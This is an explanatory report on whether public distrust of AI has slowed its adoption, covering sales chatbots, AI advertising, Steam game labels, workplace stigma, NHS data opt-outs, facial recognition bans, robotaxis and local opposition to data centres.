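People who distrust AI can also reject what others make or sell with it. A customer can hang up on a chatbot or ignore an AI-made advertisement, and a manager can turn down a job applicant who relies on ChatGPT. These reactions are easier to study than people's own use of AI, because researchers can randomly choose whom to tell that AI is involved.

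### Chatbots that sell things

The most famous result comes from *Machines vs. Humans* (Luo, Tong and colleagues, 2019), published before most people had talked to a capable chatbot. The study randomly assigned more than 6,200 customers of a financial company to get a sales call from either a human or a chatbot. Chatbots that didn't disclose that they were chatbots sold as much as proficient salespeople and four times as much as inexperienced ones. When they disclosed it before the conversation, purchases fell by about 80%.

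A sales chatbot that told customers it was a machine when it called them sold about a fifth less than an inexperienced salesperson, although the software could match a proficient one. Customers who knew they were talking to a machine were curt with it and thought it less knowledgeable and less empathetic. Sales fell less among customers who had used AI before, and when the chatbot disclosed that it was a machine later in the call.

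A more recent trial found a much smaller penalty. *Identity Disclosure and Anthropomorphism in Voice Chatbot Design* (Xu, Dai and Yan, 2026) reports a trial with 11,000 drivers on YunYou Freight, a Chinese platform that matches truck drivers with loads. Disclosing the chatbot's identity cut the response rate by about 11%, and giving the chatbot interjections and filler words made up for some of the loss. The smaller penalty doesn't show that people have become more tolerant since 2019, because the drivers were looking for work and answering a call takes less commitment than taking out a loan.

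An AI sales assistant can raise revenue even when it is labelled as AI. *Selling in the Wild* (Tannenbaum, 2026) reports a trial on 100 websites with 14.8 million visitors, run by the company that makes the assistant. A chat window introduced it as "an AI shopping assistant". Revenue per visitor, including visitors who never opened the chat, was 10% higher than on the same sites without an assistant. Any revenue lost because the word "AI" put people off was therefore smaller than the revenue the assistant added.

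Human staff also answered chats on twenty of the sites. There, 11.26% of visitors who chatted with the AI went on to buy, book or make a serious enquiry, compared with 11.20% of those who chatted with a person. These figures leave out anyone who saw that the assistant was AI and closed the window. The AI cost 1.8% as much per conversation as human staff, so a shop might keep it even if it sold somewhat less.

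Tannenbaum's trial had no assistant that hid that it was AI, so it can't measure the disclosure penalty directly. Chatbots are also far better than they were in 2019, and customers are more used to them. Shoppers choose to open a chat window, whereas a sales call interrupts them. Any of these differences could explain why Luo and colleagues found such a large penalty and Tannenbaum found no sign of one.

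### Do people click on AI-made advertisements?

People who aren't told that an advertisement was made with AI click on it about as often as on a human-made one. *AI in disguise* (Exner, Hartmann and colleagues, 2025) studied advertisements placed on news sites by the company Taboola, which gave advertisers a free tool for generating images in summer 2023. The study found 1,186 sets of advertisements in which an advertiser had launched both AI-generated and human-made images on the same day in the same campaign.

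Across these sets, people clicked on AI advertisements 0.76% of the times they appeared and on human-made ones 0.65% of the time. When the researchers compared advertisements within each set and controlled for features such as the wording, AI had no clear lead, and the difference could be anything from about 13% fewer clicks for AI images to 6% more. AdNews' *AI ads match human creative* (2026) reports that the study was commissioned by Taboola, which has an interest in this result.

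The researchers also asked five people to judge whether each image looked AI-generated. Images that looked artificial did worse:

| Who made the image | Click rate if it looked human-made or raters were unsure | Click rate if it looked AI-generated |
|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.79% | 0.62% |
| Human | 0.67% | 0.55% |

With statistical controls, AI images that raters were sure a human had made got about a third more clicks than human-made images that looked equally human. With those controls, looking artificial clearly reduced clicks only for images that AI had made. Exner and colleagues take the poor results of artificial-looking images as a sign of aversion to AI, but if viewers were avoiding whatever they believed to be AI, human-made images that looked artificial should have done just as badly. Viewers may instead have disliked flaws in the pictures, such as garish colours.

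The tool used Stable Diffusion 2, now an old image generator. *AI in disguise*, a later presentation of the study by Netzer, Hartmann and colleagues, reports that newer generators still vary in how artificial their advertisements look. Clicks also don't always lead to purchases, and among advertisements meant to sell something, the researchers found no significant difference in how often they did.

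AI images can attract more clicks than human-made ones under favourable conditions. INFORMS's *AI-Generated Ads Dramatically Outperform Human Designers in Live Campaign* (2026) describes an Instagram campaign for an outdoor-activities company in which AI images had a click rate of 0.98%, compared with 0.65% for a professional designer's. Eighteen months later, the gap had narrowed, with rates of 3.38% for the AI images and 3.24% for the designer's. The AI system had learned from earlier field tests which images people clicked on, so that testing may explain some of its advantage.

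*AI-Generated Ads Perform Worse Than Human-Made Ones* (Peruta, 2026) reached the opposite conclusion in a study of 3,000 US consumers. AI advertisements performed worse even when people couldn't identify them as AI-made, and in those cases the reason was probably lower quality rather than distrust of AI.

Disclosing the use of AI seems to do more harm than using it. NYU Stern's *The AI Advertising Paradox* (2025) describes research in which advertisements made entirely by AI got up to 19% more clicks than those by human experts, but disclosing the AI cut clicks by 31.5%. That fall is relative to unlabelled human advertisements, according to The Decoder's *Telling consumers an ad is AI-generated cuts clicks by 31 percent*. If the labelled advertisements would have got 19% more clicks than the human ones without the label, the label reduced their clicks by about 42% (0.685 divided by 1.19 is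 0.58).

Labels on social media posts have a less consistent effect. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) cites research in which labels that only identified a post as AI-generated barely changed people's intention to engage with it, while *Drowning in AI Slop* (2026) cites two studies in which engagement fell.

### Will people pay less for AI-made work?

People often think less of a painting if they believe AI made it. In experiments reviewed in *Beauty Is Human* (2026), participants also considered such paintings less valuable. In one experiment, labelling works as AI-made lowered their ratings even though participants said they couldn't tell AI works from human ones. Researchers have found similar effects for music.

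These ratings may not translate into spending. In *Struggle Premium* (2026), 72.9% of respondents said they would pay more for human-made creative work, but they didn't have to spend any money. In an experiment described in 2025, Martin Abel and Reed Johnson paid more than 650 people to read part of a short story by ChatGPT, and told half of them that a human had written it. Those who knew ChatGPT had written it rated the story as less authentic, yet they gave up as much of their pay to read the ending as those who thought the writer was human.

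Readers partway through a story already want to know what happens, so an AI label is less likely to put them off. Someone browsing in a shop sees the label before getting interested, and may never start reading.

### Video games with an AI label

Steam, the main online shop for PC games, offers the best evidence from real purchases. Since January 2024, its owner, Valve, has required developers to disclose generative AI on a game's store page. *Player Perceptions of Generative AI in Games* (2026) explains that Valve later narrowed the rule to content that ships with the game, so developers need not mention AI tools used only behind the scenes.

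Steam doesn't publish sales figures, so analysts count reviews, since games that sell more usually get more of them. PC Gamer's *Data analyst finds 'AI stigma' on Steam* reports that Ross Burton, of the market research firm Game Oracle, analysed 9,879 games from 2025. Games that disclosed AI had about 53% fewer reviews than others with similar publishers, developer experience and game type. *Three years of AI on Steam*, by the blogger fragwyz, covers all 53,597 games released between July 2023 and July 2026. AI games were about 55% as likely as other games released in the same month to reach 100 reviews, which corresponds to roughly 3,000 sales.

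These gaps are large, but the label may not cause them. A developer who can't afford an artist is more likely to use AI images and has less to spend on testing and marketing. Burton calculated that a hidden factor could explain away the result only if it nearly tripled the odds of using AI and cut reviews by 22%. A small budget could plausibly do both. The blogger's data also suggest that little effort went into many AI games. Among the AI games that flopped, 35% had a disclosure of ten words or fewer, compared with 13% of the successful ones.

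Burton found no penalty among low-quality games and a larger one among games by accomplished developers. This would be expected if the label puts buyers off, because low-quality games have few sales to lose.

People who buy AI games seem satisfied with them. Madanamootoo and Alla (2026), in *AI as a Democratizing Force in Indie Game Development*, found that the median AI-labelled game in their sample had 85.9% positive reviews, which is typical for Steam. But players who object to AI are unlikely to buy these games, and Madanamootoo and Alla both founded AI companies. Wiesinger, Pirker and Helic (2026), in *Association between Player Perception and AI Disclosure on Steam*, compared the wording of reviews for games with and without the label. About 24% of negative reviews for AI-labelled games contained words associated with criticism of AI, compared with 14% for other games. However, the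 difference was not statistically significant on their main measure, and the words included "lazy", which players use about all sorts of games.

Steam games that disclose their use of AI can still be hits. According to GamesRadar+'s *Steam games that openly use generative AI earned $660 million this year*, the high earners with AI disclosures include Call of Duty and the strategy game Stellaris. The risk of a penalty doesn't seem to deter developers much, as about one in three new games carried an AI disclosure by mid-2026.

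Steam's data would allow a better test. The blogger found that 22% of the higher-earning AI games added the label after release, many of them around the time Valve rewrote its rule in January 2026. Researchers could check whether sales of these games fell more after the label appeared than sales of unlabelled games of the same age. Comparing each game with itself would rule out most differences in quality and budget.

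### Withdrawn advertisements and no-AI pledges

In December 2025, McDonald's in the Netherlands withdrew an AI-generated Christmas advertisement after viewers complained that it was sloppy and emotionally empty. McGraw Hill, an educational publisher, reports that the fashion house Valentino also pulled an AI video. Valentino had labelled its video as AI-generated, and both companies said that people had contributed creatively, but this did little to change viewers' minds.

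The evidence of a backlash in both cases is comments, not lost sales. Many people who mocked the McDonald's advertisement online probably don't live near a Dutch McDonald's. The company still had a good reason to withdraw it, because an advertisement is supposed to make people like the brand. Coca-Cola judged the risk differently. Its AI-made Christmas advertisement drew heavy criticism in 2024, and it released another in 2025.

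Some brands now advertise that they avoid AI. In October 2025, the American clothing brand Aerie pledged not to use it to generate or alter images of people, though it still uses AI for tasks such as adjusting the lighting. PYMNTS's *When Everything Looks Like AI, Being Real Becomes the Advantage* reports that Aerie's sales in the last quarter of 2025 were 23% higher than a year earlier. This is weak evidence that the pledge worked, since sales may have risen for other reasons. Aerie's most popular campaign against AI images, with the actress Pamela Anderson, came out in spring 2026, after those sales.

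PYMNTS also cites a survey of 1,539 US consumers by Gartner, a firm that advises marketers. Half said they would rather buy from brands that avoid generative AI in their marketing. Some of them probably click on AI advertisements without knowing it, as Taboola's data suggest. Their preference can affect what they buy only if they know which brands use AI.

### What colleagues think

Customers rarely see how a company makes its products, so they have fewer chances than colleagues to notice the use of AI. *Evidence of a social evaluation penalty for using AI* (Reif, Larrick and Soll, 2025) reports four experiments with 4,439 participants. People expected others to think them less competent and less motivated if they used AI at work, and others did judge AI users that way.

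In earlier experiments by the same researchers, presented in *Impressions of employees who use AI at work* (2024), participants rated employees who got help from AI as lazier, less diligent and less competent than those who got help from another source, so the penalty is not simply for needing help. In a hiring task designed to reward good choices, participants who did not use AI themselves hired AI users less often.

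If mainly non-users penalise AI users, the penalty should shrink as more managers take up AI. But Schilke and Reimann found that people who disclosed using AI lost as much trust from frequent users as from anyone else. They measured trust, though, and a manager may trust an applicant a little less and still hire her for her skill with AI.

The penalty also depends on the task. In *The Hidden Penalty of Using AI at Work*, by Acar, Gai and colleagues (2025), reviewers assessing identical code rated the engineer's competence 9% lower if they believed the engineer had used AI. The University of Kent's *Negative perceptions of outsourcing to artificial intelligence* reports that people criticise the use of AI much less for practical tasks, such as coding and scheduling, than for social ones, where it makes the user seem to care less.

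These judgements don't necessarily come from distrust of AI, since a reviewer can trust the code completely and still think less of the engineer. That may be reasonable, because good code is weaker evidence of an engineer's skill if AI wrote most of it. But that reasoning can't justify the larger penalty that Acar and colleagues found for women and older workers, whose code was the same as everyone else's.

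### Hidden use

An employee who expects this penalty can avoid AI or use it secretly, and some probably avoid it. Reif told PsyPost that the research began with conversations with employees who hesitated to use generative AI because of the social dynamics, not its output.

Forrester's *Consumers Are Using AI — But They Still Don’t Trust It* reports that, in 2025 surveys, half of generative AI users in North America and Europe said they don't tell others they use it, citing shame and uncertainty. Forrester sells research to companies, and its question covered private use as well as work. But the University of Melbourne's study of 47 countries also found that more than half of employees had hidden their use of AI at work.

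When employees keep their ways of using AI secret, their organisation can benefit less even if the number of users stays the same. Suppose each of ten employees has found a different way to save an hour a week with AI, and each method would work for all ten. If everyone shares, each person saves ten hours and the team saves 100. If five keep their methods secret, the team saves only 55 hours, 50 from the shared methods and five from the secret ones, which only their inventors use. A survey would find that all ten use AI in both cases.

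Employees also need to tell each other when AI fails. A lawyer who catches a chatbot inventing a court case can't easily warn colleagues without admitting she used it. Her manager may attribute her faster work to talent or long hours, and so see no reason to buy better tools or train anyone else.

The same problem can slow open innovation, in which organisations develop ideas with outsiders such as customers, suppliers and universities. A design agency that hides its use of AI from clients can't publish its methods or ask those clients to help improve them. None of these studies measured how much learning is lost this way. Employees can still swap tips anonymously online, but strangers on a forum don't know their company's files, customers or rules.

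## Has distrust held back AI in health care, policing and driving?

People who distrust a chatbot can stop using it, but patients rarely choose the software that reads their scans, and people on a shopping street do not choose whether a police camera compares their faces with a watchlist. Hospitals, police forces and transport regulators make these decisions for everyone. The people affected can usually only object, vote or sue, though they can occasionally opt out, so their distrust changes adoption only if it influences the decision-makers.

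The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, asked people how confident they were that governments' use of AI would bring each of six benefits. Its *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that 43% were confident that it would produce services better suited to individuals and 42% that it would cut costs. Fewer were confident that it would treat people fairly (35%) or protect their personal information (32%). Thirty-five percent expected none of the six benefits.

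People who trust their government tend to be more hopeful about its use of AI, but people are not more hopeful in countries where trust in government is high. In Norway and Iceland, for example, more than 40% had low confidence in their government's use of AI. The best predictor of optimism about that use was the belief that the government would regulate new technologies appropriately.

The OECD reviewed 200 government uses of AI and identified public resistance as a potential challenge in almost half. Resistance tends to be greater in justice and law enforcement, yet these were the third and fourth most common areas of use. This suggests that governments often go ahead despite possible resistance, but the review covered only existing projects, so it can't show how many other projects officials decided not to start.

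### AI diagnosis

Many patients are wary of medical AI. In a May 2026 survey of 1,279 UK adults, described in Understanding Patient Data's *About the UK Patient Data Sentiment Tracker*, only 35% supported plans for doctors and nurses to use AI tools to free up time. In a 2023 survey of about 2,000 US adults by Paige Nong and Jodyn Platt, 66% had little trust in their health system to use AI responsibly.

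Experiments suggest that this wariness can affect behaviour when AI replaces a doctor. In a study published in 2019, Chiara Longoni and colleagues offered American students a free stress assessment. They described the doctor and the computer as equally accurate, but 40% of students signed up when a doctor would do the assessment, compared with 26% when a computer would. In a later experiment that used hypothetical choices, the reluctance disappeared if AI only advised a doctor who made the decision.

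Hospitals mostly use AI to advise doctors. Few patients would refuse a scan because software helps read it, and many never find out that AI was used. The American Medical Association found that the share of US doctors using AI in their work rose from 38% in 2023 to 66% in 2024, though this included AI for paperwork.

When hospitals are slow to adopt AI, the cause is often practical problems rather than patients' distrust. In 2023, England's National Health Service (NHS) began a £21 million programme to bring AI for chest X-rays and scans to 66 hospital trusts, the bodies that run its hospitals. Researchers at University College London found that the contracts took four to ten months longer to arrange than planned. By June 2025, 18 months after the deadline for the contracts, 23 of the trusts were still not using the tools. The researchers blamed busy staff, complicated purchasing and old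 IT systems that were hard to connect to the software. Some staff were also sceptical of AI or worried about who would be accountable for its mistakes.

Patients' distrust has therefore probably had little effect on AI diagnosis so far. Distrust among doctors and other staff has caused some delay, but the study can't separate that delay from the delay caused by the practical problems.

### How England's care.data programme failed

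Patients have had more influence over their data, which medical AI needs for training. The care.data programme, due to start in spring 2014, would have copied records from every family doctor in England into a central database for research and planning. It is the clearest case of distrust stopping a large use of health data, though it was not an AI project.

The NHS announced the care.data programme in a leaflet that had no opt-out form. A survey cited in *Media content analysis of general practitioners’ reactions to care.data* found that only 23% of the public remembered receiving the leaflet, and 80% of family doctors felt they did not know enough about the programme. Newspapers then reported that an NHS body had sold hospital records to insurance actuaries. NHS England paused the programme in February 2014 and closed it in July 2016. By then, according to use MY data's *Current data matters*,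 2.2% of patients had stopped the central body from sharing information that identified them.

The care.data programme had legal authority, Parliament's approval and funding. But Carter, Laurie and Dixon-Woods (2015) argued in *The social licence for research* that it lacked a "social licence", meaning public acceptance beyond what the law requires. Distrust was very probably the main reason the programme stalled for over two years before it closed. The closure itself may have had a different cause: according to The Conversation's *Care.data has been scrapped, but your health data could still be shared*, it was the easiest way for the government to withdraw earlier promises about opt-outs.

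### What opt-outs do

Since 2018, patients in England have been able to use a national opt-out to keep their confidential data out of most research and planning. In May 2021, the government announced another central database of family doctors' records, and campaigners urged people to opt out before it started. Tazare, Henderson and colleagues (2024), in *NHS national data opt-outs*, counted 1,339,862 new opt-outs in June. In July, the government postponed the database indefinitely.

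| Date | Share of patients opted out | Context |
|---|---|---|
| End of May 2021 | 2.77% | Government has just announced the new database |
| End of June 2021 | 4.97% | Campaign to opt out before a deadline |
| November 2021 | 5.39% | Database postponed indefinitely |
| November 2024 | 5.40% | A year after Palantir won its NHS contract |
| End of May 2026 | 5.62% | Parliament examines Palantir's role |

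The last two figures come from NHS England's *National Data Opt-Out* and Understanding Patient Data.

About 5% of patients had opted out when the government backed down. That was enough to embarrass ministers, and the number was growing by about 45,000 a day. Doctors and privacy groups had also objected, and nearly all of the pressure came from distrust of how the government would handle the data.

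Opt-outs can also harm research that nobody was protesting against. Tazare and colleagues imagine a study of 10 million adults with an 80% chance of detecting that a rare cancer has become 22% more common. That chance would fall to 78% if 5% of people opted out at random, and to 71% if 20% did. The problem is more serious if people don't opt out at random. If people with anxiety and people with a rare cancer were both unusually likely to opt out, the two conditions could appear to be linked in the remaining data even if they aren't.

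Nobody knows how much opt-outs distort real studies, because researchers can't examine the missing records. The privacy campaign group medConfidential (2026) argues that if opt-outs had done significant damage during the pandemic, researchers would have said so loudly.

### The dispute over Palantir

Palantir is an American company that sells data and AI software to armed forces, intelligence agencies and businesses. In November 2023, NHS England awarded a group led by Palantir a contract worth up to £330 million over seven years to build the Federated Data Platform. It combines information about waiting lists, free beds, operating schedules and the like that hospitals hold in separate systems. Critics objected to the political views of Palantir's founders and to making the NHS dependent on one foreign supplier.

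The government attributes a recent rise in opt-outs to this dispute. In August 2026, the health minister James Frith told MPs that about 60,000 more patients had opted out in four months, compared with a spike of about 20,000 when the platform was announced. Frith wrote that he was "concerned about mistrust of Palantir", according to The Next Web's *Health minister says mistrust of Palantir is pushing NHS patients to opt*. But 60,000 people are about 0.1% of England's population, and patients opted out roughly 90 times as fast in June 2021.

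Far more people say that Palantir makes them want to opt out. In Understanding Patient Data's survey, 33% remembered news about the company, and 41% of those, or about one adult in seven, said it made them more likely to opt out or stay opted out. These answers are a poor guide to behaviour, since 27% of respondents thought they had already opted out, about five times the official share for England. Among those who remembered news about two other health data projects, 29% and 30% also said it made them more likely to opt out, so only about 11 or 12 points of the 41% seem specific to Palantir.

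According to a minister's answer published in Parallel Parliament's *NHS* (2026), the national opt-out does not currently apply to the NHS platform that runs on Palantir's software. A patient who opts out in protest at Palantir therefore withdraws her records from medical research, but Palantir's software continues to process them.

Hospital trusts, however, can refuse the platform, according to Mathieson's *NHS patients can't opt out of Palantir's data platform* (2026). By the end of February 2026, 168 trusts had signed up and 123 were using it, according to The International Risk Podcast's *Can Patients Trust Palantir with Their Health Data?*. The other trusts did not necessarily stay out because of distrust. In the Health and Social Care Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026), Matt Hennessy, who runs data for the NHS in Greater Manchester, said that some organisations already had similar tools,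 and that the platform was much more helpful to those that had relied on spreadsheets. Sarah Scobie of the Nuffield Trust, a health think tank, added that nobody had yet properly evaluated the platform's benefits.

Two parliamentary committees urged the government to end Palantir's NHS contract when its first term ran out in early 2027. The health committee's reasons included mistrust among the public and doctors and thin evidence of benefit, according to Healthcare Management's *Government urged to drop Palantir's Federated Data Platform*. In November 2026, ministers instead extended the contract by two years, to March 2029. A review had found that changing supplier within four months would be too disruptive, according to Novara Media's *UK Government to Extend Palantir’s NHS Contract by Two Years* (2026).

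Campaigners celebrated the 2029 end date for Palantir's NHS contract (Good Law Project, *WIN*, 2026), while Palantir called the extension "good news for patients and for the NHS" (Stan, *UK to end Palantir's NHS contract in 2029, not now*, 2026). The original contract allowed extensions until 2031, so the government has given up two possible years. It will start looking for a supplier in late 2027 and wants more room for British technology, but has not said whether Palantir may bid.

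Distrust has so far changed this project but not stopped it. It probably contributed to the shorter contract, since Frith worried openly about losing patients' and doctors' support. But ministers also wanted to avoid depending on one supplier, which would be sensible even if nobody distrusted Palantir. In the short term, that dependence protected the company because the NHS could not replace it quickly.

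### Facial recognition bans and their limits

Distrust has had its most direct effect in policing. In May 2019, San Francisco became the first large US city to ban its police from using facial recognition, which compares a face in a picture with a database of known faces. More than a dozen other cities followed, including Boston, Portland and Minneapolis. In June 2020, during protests over the police killing of George Floyd, Amazon suspended sales of its facial recognition software to police and IBM left the business.

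These bans are good evidence that distrust can stop a technology, because the software was cheap and already on sale, and the councils cited the danger to civil rights. But the bans had a limited effect on police work. Police in San Francisco and Boston were not using facial recognition when their cities banned it, though San Francisco's had tested it. The Washington Post later reported that officers in San Francisco and Austin, which also restricts the technology, had asked neighbouring forces to run searches for them.

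Some governments soon loosened their restrictions. New Orleans banned facial recognition in December 2020, then allowed it for investigating violent crimes in July 2022, after a sharp rise in murders. In 2021, Virginia barred local police from using it without the state legislature's approval, but a year later replaced that requirement with a set of conditions on its use. Residents may have distrusted the software as much as before but become more afraid of crime.

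City bans also don't bind the federal government. By January 2026, immigration agents were using a phone app to identify people on the streets of Minneapolis, where distrust had led the city to bar its own police from using such software.

Britain never had comparable bans. In 2020, the Court of Appeal ruled that South Wales Police had used live facial recognition unlawfully, partly because the force had not done enough to check whether the software was biased. The force later resumed using the technology under new policies. In January 2026, the government announced plans to increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

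Most people probably never opposed police use of facial recognition outright. In a Pew survey from November 2021, 46% of US adults thought its widespread use by police would be good for society, 27% thought it would be bad, and the rest were unsure. Biały and colleagues found that people are generally less supportive of AI in surveillance than in medical diagnosis, but supporters can still outnumber opponents. Organised civil liberties groups and sympathetic councils got the bans passed, and in San Francisco they could do so without persuading the rest of the country.

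### What difference did racial error rates make?

Opponents of facial recognition got some of their best evidence from tests that measured bias. In 2018, Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested three commercial systems that classified a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men, but as high as 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Identifying someone is a different task, so these figures don't measure how often police software picks the wrong person.

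Better evidence came in December 2019, when the US National Institute of Standards and Technology published tests of 189 facial recognition algorithms. Many were 10 to 100 times more likely to wrongly match two different people who were Black or Asian than two who were white. The most accurate algorithms had much smaller gaps. The results came seven months too late to influence San Francisco's ban, but they helped campaigners elsewhere.

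Racial errors in facial recognition have also harmed individuals. In January 2020, Detroit police arrested Robert Williams, a Black man, for a theft he had not committed. Software had wrongly matched his driving licence photograph to a blurry image of the thief. The police kept the technology but agreed in a 2024 settlement not to arrest anyone solely because of a facial recognition result.

Objections to facial recognition based on its error rates weaken as the software improves. Virginia's 2022 law, for example, requires an algorithm that has scored at least 98% in federal tests, with little difference between demographic groups. Many supporters of the San Francisco ban also objected that accurate facial recognition would let the police follow everyone, a concern that a better algorithm can't resolve.

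Police may also keep using software they know is biased. In December 2025, the British government published tests of a system that searches police photographs of people taken into custody. At one setting, it produced false matches in 5.5% of searches for Black people and 4.0% for Asian people, compared with 0.04% for white people. Police leaders had earlier ordered a stricter setting that reduced the gap, but they reversed the order after forces complained that the share of searches producing a possible match had fallen from 56% to 14%. The government said it had bought a replacement algorithm without significant bias.

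Distrust stopped facial recognition in some cities, delayed it by a year or two in others and led to conditions on its use elsewhere. Distrust was almost certainly the main cause of the bans, but there is little sign that it reduced police use of the technology across the United States or Britain for long.

### Robotaxis grow while most people say no

In a February 2026 survey of 5,119 US adults, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 71% would be not too comfortable or not at all comfortable riding in a self-driving car, while 23% would be at least somewhat comfortable. In a YouGov survey, 78% said they would choose a taxi with a human driver over a self-driving one if price and convenience were the same.

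Fear of driverless cars has fallen little over the years. The motoring organisation AAA found that the share of US drivers who would be too afraid to ride in one fell from 78% in early 2017 to 63% that December. *Consumer Trust in Self-Driving Car Technology Has Made a Sudden U-Turn* (Korosec, 2018) describes how the share rose again after a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in March 2018. In 2025 it was still about six in ten, according to *Fear in Self-Driving Vehicles Persists* (Puma). In Gallup polls reported by UPI, the share of Americans who considered driverless cars the safest option fell from 18% in 2018 to 13% in 2025.

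Meanwhile, paid driverless rides have grown quickly. By September 2026, Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, had opened its driverless taxis to the public in 14 cities, according to *Waymo expands driverless robotaxi service to 3 major US cities* (Compton, 2026). Using the state regulator's data, Hubbard (2026) calculates in *Waymo’s California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* that Waymo completed 1,528,823 rides in California that month, 50% more than a year earlier.

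The two trends are compatible because a robotaxi company doesn't need most people to trust it. The 23% who would be comfortable amount to about 60 million adults, far more than Waymo's fleet could carry. So far, only 5% of US adults have been in a driverless car, according to *5% of Americans say they've ridden in a driverless car* (Bishop, 2026). *USC Survey Finds Angelenos Wary of Driverless Cars* (2026) reports that just 5% of Los Angeles County residents surveyed had recently used one, even though Waymo has run a public service there since 2024.

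Some riders evidently prefer a car with no driver. When the price-comparison app Obi checked San Francisco fares in spring 2025, Waymo's were on average 30% to 40% higher than Uber's and Lyft's, but people still paid them. This is consistent with the YouGov poll, since these riders may all belong to the minority who would not choose a human driver.

Distrust could start to limit demand once there are plenty of driverless cars. In the third quarter of 2026, 47.9% of the miles Waymo drove in California were without a passenger, up from 41.1% in the previous quarter. Hubbard suggests that the fleet may have grown faster than demand, but also that Waymo may have been preparing new areas or recovering from a pause in motorway driving. Rides dipped during the summer, but the dip coincided with that pause, so a sudden loss of trust probably didn't cause it.

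### Does riding change people's minds?

The TBD National Center, a transport research centre at the University of Texas, surveyed 8,567 people and found that those who had ridden in a self-driving car were about three times as likely as others to feel comfortable riding alone in one. This may be partly because people who are already comfortable with the cars are more likely to try one.

Comparing places avoids part of this problem, because many residents see the cars every day without having chosen to ride in them. In a survey described by InsideEVs, 56% of women in areas with Waymo worried more about the technology's safety than about harassment or assault by a human driver, compared with 69% of women elsewhere. In a 2026 poll of San Francisco voters, 42% called self-driving cars a good thing and 18% had a negative view, according to Mass Transit's *New poll shows what San Francisco residents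 really think about Waymo cars*. But San Franciscans may always have been keener on new technology than other Americans.

Changes within the city are more informative. In polls by GrowSF, a political group that supports robotaxis, support for them among San Francisco voters rose from 44% in 2023 to 67% in 2025, as the cars went from a limited service to an ordinary sight. Each poll asked different people, and GrowSF had an interest in the result, but such a large rise is hard to explain unless experience had some effect. That experience may have been taking a ride, hearing a friend recommend one or sharing the road with the cars safely for two years. A company could measure the effect of a ride by giving free ones to a random selection of people on its waiting list and surveying everyone on the list a month later.

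### Regulators can keep the cars out

Distrust among regulators has had larger effects than distrust among passengers, because regulators decide whether a service may operate at all. Arizona's governor suspended Uber's tests after one of its cars killed a pedestrian in 2018. In October 2023, a car from Waymo's rival Cruise dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street after another vehicle had knocked her into its path. California suspended Cruise's permits and accused it of withholding video of the dragging. General Motors, which owned Cruise, stopped funding its robotaxis in December 2024, citing the cost and growing competition. Waymo continued to expand in San Francisco, so California had acted on distrust of Cruise rather than of self-driving cars in general.

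Elected officials have also delayed robotaxis before any accident had occurred. In February 2026, New York's governor withdrew a proposal to allow commercial robotaxis outside New York City because it lacked support in the state legislature. Taxi drivers had campaigned against it, partly over jobs. That concern would remain even if everyone thought the cars were safe.

Public fear alone doesn't seem to determine which governments allow driverless cars. In YouGov's *How do people in eight countries feel about self-driving cars, buses, trains*, a November 2026 survey, Britons were the most wary, with 73% uneasy about driverless cars. Yet in 2025 the British government had brought forward the date for commercial trials by at least a year, to spring 2026. Distrust has delayed driverless services in some places and helped to end one company's, but the industry has kept growing. It is hard to say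 how much faster it would have grown with more public trust, because companies also had to make the cars work, map each city and pay for the fleet.

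## Has public opposition slowed the building of data centres?

Public opinion has a more direct influence on data centres than on most of the AI that runs in them, because developers usually need approval from a town or county, where officials depend on local residents' votes. A robotaxi company, by contrast, can often start work once a state regulator agrees. In Festus, Missouri, voters removed all four council members who had approved a data centre, according to The Maine Monitor's *Jay data center can proceed after clearing legislative hurdle*.

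### Opposition rose while opinion of AI stayed the same

The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to Local Data Centers Rises Sharply, Annenberg Survey Finds* (2026) compares a US survey from February and March with one of 1,320 adults from June and July. The share who opposed new data centres in their area rose from 49% to 61%, and the share in favour fell from 21% to 14%. No other answer about AI in these surveys has changed as much.

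Opinion of AI barely changed between the two surveys. The share of people who expected AI to affect the country negatively over the next ten years fell from 42% to 39%. In both surveys, about two-thirds thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. Growing distrust of AI therefore can't explain the sudden rise in opposition to data centres.

Existing distrust might still have contributed. Some people who already disliked AI may have had no opinion on data centres until they heard about one planned nearby. If so, people who think better of AI should be less opposed, and the survey gives little sign of this:

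| Use of AI in the past month | Expect AI to affect the US negatively | Oppose new data centres in their area |
|---|---|---|
| None | 54% | 64% |
| Light | 40% | 60% |
| Heavy | 29% | 60% |

Opposition to a local data centre differs by four points between non-users and heavy users of AI, a gap small enough to be due to chance. The same groups differ by 25 points in whether they expect AI to harm the country. If people who expect harm were 40 points more likely than others to oppose a local data centre (an invented figure), the gap in opposition would be about ten points. How much people used AI at the time of the first survey also did not predict whether they opposed data centres later.

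However, people can use AI without trusting the companies behind it. Adults under 30 use chatbots the most and are also the most opposed to local data centres (70%). Democrats have less confidence in AI companies than Republicans do, and more of them oppose local data centres (69%, compared with 54% of Republicans). Distrust of the companies could therefore explain some of the opposition, even if distrust of chatbots explains very little.

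Campaigners against data centres mostly give local reasons. Data Center Watch's *$64 billion of data center projects have been blocked or delayed* lists electricity bills, water, noise, property values and the loss of green space. Most of these objections could apply to any large industrial building, but Fortune (2026) cites a Gallup survey in which more Americans opposed a local data centre (71%) than a nuclear or gas plant.

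Some of the opposition clearly comes from people who live elsewhere. TechSpot's *AI data center boom hits growing resistance* (2026) reports that a petition against a project in Tennessee drew more than 500,000 signatures. Few of the signers can have lived near the site, so most were probably concerned about AI, technology companies or the environment in general rather than their own water supply.

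### How much have opponents stopped?

The most widely quoted figures come from Data Center Watch, which tracks opposition across the United States. Its *Q1 2026* (2026) reports that local opposition blocked or delayed at least 75 projects worth about $130 billion between January and March. TechSpot reports that the count fell to 45 projects worth $68 billion in the next three months. Those projects still made up more than half of the large developments that Data Center Watch began tracking in that period.

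Data Center Watch belongs to 10a Labs, which sells the full reports and priced an earlier quarterly one at $2,500. Developers and investors have more reason to buy a report about political risk if the risk looks large. That is a reason to check what the figures include, though it doesn't make them wrong.

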